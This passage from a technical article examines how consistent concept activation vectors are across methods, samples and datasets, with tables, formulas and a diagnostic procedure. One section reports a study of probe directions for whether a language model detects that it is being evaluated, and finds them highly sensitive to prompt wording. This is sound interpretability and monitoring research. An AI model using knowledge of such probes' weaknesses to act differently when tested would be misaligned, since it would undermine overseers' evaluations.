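Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a calculation that looks slightly different from the mean difference. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the images, concept and reference together, from the average of the concept images. With n₁ concept images and n₀ references, this gives

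m₁ − (n₁m₁ + n₀m₀)/(n₁ + n₀) = [n₀/(n₁ + n₀)] × (m₁ − m₀)

At length 1, the FastCAV vector and the mean-difference CAV are identical, so any difference in consistency between them must come from the boundary.

FastCAV places the boundary at the average of all the images, which is halfway between the groups only if they are equally large. With ten references per concept image, the boundary is one eleventh of the way from the reference average to the concept average. In the earlier class-balance example, with centres 4 apart, the boundary is 0.36 from the reference centre, and the classifier would label 36% of references "striped". Logistic regression shifts its boundary in the opposite direction, toward the concept images. An analyst who uses FastCAV for labelling should therefore use equal numbers of concept and reference images or set a new threshold.

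FastCAV's main benefit is speed. Across several image networks, it was on average 46.4 times as fast as a support vector machine, and at most 63.6 times as fast. This can make hundreds of repeat runs practical in layers with up to a million coordinates.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also report that FastCAV is more stable than the support vector machine and performs similarly. They used 60 concept images per concept and averaged the results over 30 new sets of 60 random images, so they mainly tested sensitivity to the choice of random images. Their proof that both methods find the same direction assumes Gaussian groups of equal size, with uncorrelated noise that is equally strong in every direction. The noise in the correlated example violates this assumption, and the vectors that Pahde and colleagues measured in VGG16 also differed clearly between methods.

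### Split-half agreement in language models

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) directly compared the consistency of the two kinds of vector in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They tested sentiment directions in four language models, using English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages covering 25 topics. Each pair contained one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic.

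They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other 15 to measure agreement. They split the 15 topics into groups of seven and eight, computed a vector from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two vectors over 20 such splits. They kept each topic's four pairs in the same group so that the vectors would not agree merely because the groups shared a topic. The classifier was a penalised logistic regression on standardised activations, with its weights converted back to the original coordinates.

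The next table gives the English results for activations at the last token, the final piece of text that the model processes.

| Model | Mean difference | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.858 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.877 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.812 | 0.397 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.741 | 0.481 |

For Gemma 4 E2B, the mean differences were about 31 degrees apart, and the classifier weights were 59 degrees apart. A classifier in the same layer, fitted to the ten selection topics, labelled 98.3% of the evaluation messages correctly.

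Mean differences agreed better in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations that had a suitable layer. In 17 of these, the approximate 95% interval for the difference in agreement excluded zero. The 23 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and texts.

Said and colleagues are cautious about generalising. They chose each layer because mean differences agreed well there, and didn't repeat the comparison in layers chosen for stable classifier weights. They used only one penalty strength and one kind of contrast, and they didn't adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons or check their coverage for classifier weights. A stronger penalty might narrow the gap. But because they standardised the activations, even a very strong penalty would give the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, which is a different direction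 from the mean difference itself.

Their data also show the risk of choosing a method by agreement alone. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, with activations averaged over the whole text, mean differences in one layer had a split-half cosine of 0.943. But the sentiment direction in that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues excluded the layer because its sentiment direction was almost entirely about length.

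### Which classifier suits which use

The mean difference is the better default for steering, for removing a concept, and for TCAV scores. It estimates how activations change with the concept, has no fitting noise and no penalty to tune, and agreed better between samples in the most direct comparison. This advice depends on well-matched examples. If the two groups also differ in background, length or source, the mean difference includes that difference in full.

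For labelling images, a penalised classifier is usually better than mean differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can separate groups whose means don't show the best dividing line. In language models, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that logistic regression with 400 training examples ranked all new examples of the concept above all other examples in 67% of test cases, against 17% for mean differences. The difference in performance was usually small, but it was large for a few concepts, including "deception" and "causation". Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend considering classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present.

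A penalised classifier can also give a better direction when the analyst can't collect matched examples and the groups differ in an unrelated feature that varies widely within each group. The classifier needs enough images to estimate that variation, and the penalty should stay fixed across runs. A deterministic solver is preferable to stochastic gradient descent when the layer is small enough.

An analyst can use the classifier to label images and the mean difference to steer the model, and test each for consistency in its own role. Computing both from the same example set takes little extra computation and shows whether they agree. A low cosine similarity between them may come from correlated noise, unequal variances or too few images. If it stays low as the example set grows, the two methods are estimating different directions, and the analyst has to decide which one the task requires.

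## Comparing separately collected example sets and explaining disagreement

Even the best classifier can't make up for example sets that show different things. When two people independently collect images of the same concept, their CAVs may disagree because of sampling noise, different kinds of reference images, or differences in how their pictures show the concept. A low cosine similarity between the CAVs isn't enough to identify the cause.

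### Thirty-two concepts in two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran this test on a single ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, with two public datasets in place of two analysts. Both datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), have labels for the objects in each image. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, the researchers fitted one penalised logistic regression per dataset to the activations of the last hidden layer, using 60% of the images.

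| Concept | Cosine between the two CAVs | AUC in Pascal | AUC in ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Average of all 32 | 0.087 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

AUC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier scores a random concept image higher than a random image without the concept. The classifiers did well on new images from their own dataset, but the two CAVs for a concept were about 85 degrees apart on average. (The average cosine is given as 0.078 in the paper's text, not 0.087.) In a layer with 512 units, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044, so the "bag" and "rock" vectors are no more alike than unrelated directions.

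Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' content cause the disagreement. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show little besides a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. By the earlier formula for logistic regression, a different share of dogs should mainly move the intercept of the "dog" classifier. But it also changes the references for every other concept, such as "rock" and "bag", because those references include pictures of dogs.

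The study doesn't separate this explanation from several others. A concept that appears in 1% of the images has only about 120 training examples in ADE20k and 60 in Pascal, so some of the disagreement must be sampling noise. The researchers also tuned the penalty separately for each classifier. Logistic regression accounts for correlations within each group, so two datasets with the same mean difference can still give different vectors.

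A comparison with agreement inside each dataset would have helped. Let c_AB be the cosine between CAVs from collections A and B, and let c_A and c_B be the cosines between CAVs from two separate samples of the same size within A and within B. For mean-difference CAVs, the cosine that unlimited images would give is about

ρ = c_AB / √(c_A × c_B)

The formula works because sampling noise lengthens the vectors without changing their expected dot product, and dividing by √(c_A × c_B) corrects for the extra length. Psychologists use the same correction when they correlate two unreliable tests.

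Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report c_A or c_B, but ρ would reach 0.5 only if CAVs from two samples of the same dataset had an average cosine as low as about 0.17. Said and colleagues found cosines of 0.40 to 0.68 between classifier weights in language models, even with far fewer examples. The settings are too different for a firm conclusion, but the two image datasets probably give different directions.

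A second method, Network Dissection, supports this reading. It names individual units by the concept that activates them most. When Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to 123 units of the same network, about half received very different names with the two datasets (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Noise in fitting logistic regressions can't explain these differences, because Network Dissection doesn't fit a classifier.

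They recommend choosing example images that resemble the network's training data, and they offer a way to measure the resemblance. They kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only its last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original scene predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is somewhat closer to the training data. The check needs thousands of images, so it is useful for choosing between large datasets but not for judging a set of 100 striped pictures.

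### What the references contribute

*Concept activation vectors* treats the examples as random draws and derives the average and the covariance of the resulting CAV. With m₁ and S₁ as the mean and covariance of the concept activations, m₀ and S₀ as those of the references, and n and N as the numbers of images, the mean-difference CAV w has

E[w] = m₁ − m₀

Cov(w) = S₁/n + S₀/N

These formulas hold for any sample size and don't require Gaussian clouds. The sum of the covariance's diagonal entries is the sampling variance T from earlier sections.

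The reference distribution appears in both formulas, but only its contribution to the covariance shrinks as N grows. If a second collection has the means m₁′ and m₀′, the expected difference between the two CAVs is

(m₁ − m₁′) − (m₀ − m₀′)

and no number of images removes it. *Concept activation vectors* calls the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and argues that earlier work largely overlooked its effect. The paper also demonstrates that someone can deliberately manipulate a CAV to change the TCAV scores.

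Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer task shows how this dependence affects a vector's meaning. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and fitted 30 CAVs per concept, using 70 expert-labelled images of each. Random references gave poor accuracy. References that lacked the concept made the vectors for "regular vascular structures" and its opposite unexpectedly similar, but this similarity disappeared with random references.

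The formula for the mean suggests why. Suppose that visible vascular structures of any kind shift the average activations by a vector p, and that regular ones add a further shift q while irregular ones add −q, with p and q perpendicular. Measured against images without vascular structures, the two CAVs are p + q and p − q, and their cosine is

(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

This is −1 only if p is zero. The reported value of 0.11 would mean that ‖p‖² is 1.25 times ‖q‖², so 56% of the vector's squared length would represent "vascular structures are present" and 44% would represent "they are regular". The real vectors also contain sampling noise, some of it shared, so these percentages are only illustrative. An analyst who wants a vector for regularity alone can get one, 2q, by using irregular structures as the references for regular ones.

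The problems with the vectors were not apparent from the TCAV scores. The scores were broadly similar with both kinds of reference, many of them agreed across layers, and the irregular and atypical features had high scores for malignant lesions, as doctors would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores, since one set classified poorly and the other seemed to represent something different from its labels.

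### The position of the concept in the image

Two collections can also differ in where the concept appears in the image. Image search results may show a striped shirt in the middle of the frame, while street scenes may show a striped awning near the top.

Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, their synthetic dataset. They fitted CAVs to one set of images with stripes only on the left and another with stripes only on the right. Both kinds of CAV distinguished left-hand stripes from right-hand stripes, although the two sets show the same texture. Maps of the CAVs for "red" show how this happens. Almost all of each CAV's magnitude was at the positions where red shapes had appeared in its examples.

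The effect appears even in a layer with one channel and two positions. If stripes raise the activation by 2 wherever they appear, left-hand stripes shift the average activations by (2, 0) and right-hand stripes by (0, 2), so the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0. If the analyst averages the activations over positions before computing the CAVs, both shifts become 1 and the disagreement disappears. This is another reason to prefer the 1D-CAVs from Mikriukov and colleagues when location doesn't matter.

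A concept's position in the example images sometimes matters. Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on classes that depended on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the vectors for left-hand stripes and left-hand triangles had high TCAV scores, while the right-hand versions often didn't differ significantly from random vectors. The two stripes vectors disagreed because the network treats the two positions differently, and averaging over positions would have hidden this. The researchers found preliminary signs of the same effect in a vision transformer, though the scores varied much less with position.

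In the skin-cancer task, the vector for "dark borders" had an unintended position bias, with most of its length at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images raised the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that the original examples were one-sided. But flipping made the vector only slightly less lopsided, so the network itself may represent a border at the top differently from one at the bottom.

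### Identical items under different prompts

Language models provide the clearest demonstration that agreement within a set can mislead. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a direction meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. The standard method takes the average activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. The resulting direction is a mean-difference CAV computed from whole prompts instead of images.

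Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. For example, one evaluation text describes supervisors watching a trial, and one ordinary-use text describes the model serving an app in production. Pairing every evaluation text with every ordinary-use text gives 36 pairs of texts, which Noël calls wrappers, and each pair surrounded the same tasks. The experiment covered ten models from four families.

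| Comparison | Average over all tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrapper, separate halves of the tasks | 0.9995 | 0.9835 |
| Different wrappers | 0.3749 | 0.3520 |

Within one wrapper, the direction is almost perfectly reproducible, and a single task recovers it with a cosine of 0.9925. With a different wrapper, the direction turns by about 68 degrees. The wrapper's own words could have caused this gap, because an average over all tokens includes them, but the last token gives nearly the same result (last column).

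Noël also splits the variance of the directions. About 27.3% is common to all wrappers, 39.9% comes from the evaluation text and 31.5% from the text about ordinary use. These shares imply that the measured average cosine of 0.3749 slightly overstates the agreement between independently written texts. Each wrapper is compared with 35 others, ten of which share one of its two texts. If all the directions have similar lengths, pairs that share an evaluation text should have a cosine of about 0.67, pairs that share the other text about 0.59, and pairs that share neither about 0.27. The average over all 35 is then 0.375, which matches the measurement. Two researchers who wrote their own texts from scratch should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees.

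The choice of wrapper also changed whether the directions seemed to work better or worse in larger models. Noël scored how well each direction separated new test prompts from ordinary ones in four sizes of Qwen2.5. With one evaluation text held fixed, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, depending only on the text about ordinary use. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were fairly repeatable on separate halves of the scoring data, so they weren't just noise.

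Some of the disagreement between directions arises because the example texts describe different things, such as a leaderboard, a certification exam or a supervised trial. This is a problem because the method's users call all of these "evaluation", and the method provides no way to choose between them.

Resampling can't detect this because every subset of the tasks carries the same wrapper. The same applies to image collections. Suppose the concept shifts the average activations by a vector of squared length D², and some irrelevant feature of the collection, such as its lighting, adds a perpendicular shift of squared length U². Two samples from that collection share both shifts, so their expected cosine is

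(D² + U²) / (D² + U² + T)

The irrelevant feature raises agreement within a collection. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions and 50 images per side, D² is 100 and T is 80, which gives 0.56. If U² is also 100, agreement within the collection rises to 0.71, but agreement between two collections whose irrelevant features are unrelated falls to 100/280 = 0.36. A biased collection can therefore look more consistent than a clean one, whether consistency is measured with new seeds, bootstrap samples or split halves. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise separate the random choice of references, which their 1/N law describes, from the effects of dataset and position.

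Noël's paper also includes a case where the individual items do matter. The wording varies from item to item in the sets of contrasting prompts that Archit Manek released for an earlier study. One item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full-set direction, although separate halves of the set agreed at 0.931. Resampling shows how much a direction depends on what varies within the set, so it is more informative when the examples are varied. Even so, the agreement between halves doesn't predict agreement with a set someone else wrote.

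To reduce the disagreement, each collection needs more variety in the feature that differs between collections. If the effects of new wrappers average out independently, a direction based on six pairs of texts that share nothing would have a cosine of about 0.69 with a direction from six new pairs, and reaching 0.90 would take about 24 pairs on each side. More tasks would barely help. For the scores that compare models, Noël estimates that unlimited tasks would raise a reliability coefficient from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

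### A procedure for diagnosing disagreement

The following steps assume two collections, A and B, and mean-difference CAVs. The same steps apply to other classifiers, but the corrected cosine ρ is then only approximate. Each step keeps the corrections from the previous ones.

1. **Compare agreement within and between the collections.** Split each collection in half, correct the cosine between the halves to full size with the Spearman–Brown formula, and compute ρ. Average over several splits. If ρ is close to 1, sampling noise explains the disagreement. With noisy data ρ can exceed 1 by chance, so it should come with an interval from resampling the images.
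2. **Increase the sample.** Double the numbers of concept images and references in both collections. The cosines within each collection should rise towards 1, and the cosine between them should rise towards ρ. If ρ itself changes a lot, the new images probably differ from the old ones.
3. **Swap only the references.** Refit both CAVs with references from A's source, then with references from B's source. This needs no new concept images. Use separate draws for the two CAVs, because shared references would make them look more alike. Fit an unrelated concept with the same references too. If it agrees with "striped" almost as well as the two "striped" vectors agree with each other, the references are producing the agreement.
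4. **Match background and position.** List visible features, such as lighting, setting and the place of the object in the frame, and count how often each one occurs among the concept images and the references. Then select, crop or edit pictures until the shares are equal. To test for position, mirror all the concept images and references in one half of a collection and compare its CAV with that of the unmirrored half. A cosine well below the ordinary split-half value means that the left–right position affects the vector.
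5. **Cluster the concept examples.** Pool the concept images from both collections, use half of them to find clusters in activation space, and assign the other half to the nearest cluster. Train one classifier per cluster and collection on that other half. Then compare CAVs from A and B within a cluster and across clusters.

Clustering needs a control because a method such as k-means splits even a single round cloud of points into clusters. The analyst can simulate points from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real images, cluster them the same way, and check whether the real clusters are more clearly separated than the simulated ones.

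| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one collection disagree as much as the two collections do | Too few examples | The cosine keeps rising as the sample doubles, and ρ is near 1 | Collect more images, using the earlier sample-size formula |
| Each collection agrees with itself, and the two agree once their references come from one source | Reference shift | The same concept images give different CAVs with references from A and from B | Choose references that fit the question, and use and report one source |
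| Disagreement remains with common references but disappears after matching | Correlated feature, including position | Editing or mirroring the pictures changes the CAV | Match the references to the concept images, vary the feature, or average over positions |
| Disagreement remains after matching, and both collections contribute to each cluster in different proportions | Several regions | CAVs from A and B agree within a cluster but not across clusters | Fix the mixture, use one CAV per cluster, or use a concept activation region |
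| Each cluster comes almost entirely from one collection | Two meanings under one label | People who don't know the source sort the images into two kinds and would name them differently | Rewrite the definition or split the label |

### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. Two analysts each collect 100 striped images and 100 reference images, then fit a mean-difference CAV in a layer with 2,000 units. Within each group of images, the variance is 1 along nearly every direction. The table shows the average difference between the striped and reference images along the four perpendicular directions that matter, which the analysts can't see.

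| Direction | Collection A | Collection B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 8 | 8 | The concept itself |
| Fabric (+) or fences (−) | 4 | −4 | 90% of A's striped pictures show fabric, and 90% of B's show fences |
| Brightness | 0 | 6 | B's striped pictures come from sunny days |
| White background | 0 | −6 | B's references are product photographs |

The true differences have squared lengths of 80 for A and 152 for B, and their dot product is 64 − 16 = 48. T is 40 with 100 images per side and 20 with 200. From the second row of the next table onwards, the analysts use 200 images per side and replace any they discard.

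| Step | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 100 images per side | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 200 images per side | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| References from A's source for both | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Brightness matched | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Equal shares of fabric and fences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In the first row, samples from B agree better with each other because of brightness and the white background, so their higher agreement is not a reason to trust B more. When the analysts remove these features, agreement within B falls and agreement between the collections rises.

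Doubling the sample raises the cosine between the collections' vectors only from 0.32 to 0.37 and leaves ρ at 0.44, so sampling noise isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Swapping the references rotates B's vector by about 29 degrees but raises ρ by only 0.06, because other differences remain. Matching brightness brings ρ to 0.60.

The analysts then cluster half of the pooled striped pictures and find one cluster of fabric and one of fences. The other half, which they use for fitting, includes 90 fabric pictures from A and 10 from B. The two fabric CAVs have a cosine of only 0.47. Noise can explain this low value, because with 10 pictures T for B's fabric vector is 210, and the expected ρ after correction for noise is 1. When the analysts collect 90 more fabric pictures from B's source, the cosine rises to 0.74. In contrast, A's fabric CAV and B's fence CAV have a cosine of 0.32 and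 a ρ of 0.44.

Both collections therefore contain the same two regions in different proportions. With equal shares of fabric and fences, the two CAVs point along the stripes direction, and the remaining gap between 0.76 and 1 is sampling noise. A single vector works well here because both regions lie in that direction from the references. If fabric and fences had nothing in common in this layer, two separate vectors would be better.

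With its boundary halfway between the two averages, A's classifier recognised 97% of new striped pictures from A's source but only 69% of those from B's. Nearly all the striped pictures it missed in A's own collection showed fences, so checking its errors could have revealed the problem before anyone collected a second set.

### Causes the checks can't separate

The checks can't show whether two clusters are two forms of one concept or two concepts with the same name. Striped fabric and zigzag fabric might form separate clusters, just as striped fabric and striped fences do. Whether a zigzag counts as a stripe depends on the written definition, so people have to decide, preferably without knowing which collection each picture came from.

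They also can't separate a concept from a feature that always accompanies it. In the invented case, the analysts could match brightness because some fences stand in the shade. But if every fence picture were outdoors and every fabric picture indoors, they couldn't select pictures that would show whether the objects or the setting made the vectors differ. Edited or artificial images might show this, if the network responds to them as it does to photographs.

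Unusually bright concept images and unusually dark references have the same effect on a mean-difference CAV, because the vector depends only on the difference between the two averages. Swapping the references shows whether they differ between A and B, but not which set is the right comparison, which depends on what the analyst wants to learn from the vector.

A long, continuous cloud can also look like two regions, particularly if each analyst sampled one end of it. The simulated control helps only if the real cloud is roughly Gaussian. More pictures from the middle of the range would fill the gap if the cloud is continuous, but such pictures may be hard to find.

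All five steps start from a disagreement, so they can't find a bias that both collections share. If both analysts take their pictures from the same search engine and it returns mostly fabric, the two CAVs will agree, with ρ close to 1, but neither will represent fences. Of the tests here, only a comparison with a third collection from a different kind of source could reveal the shared bias, and the analyst has to choose that source without knowing what the bias is.
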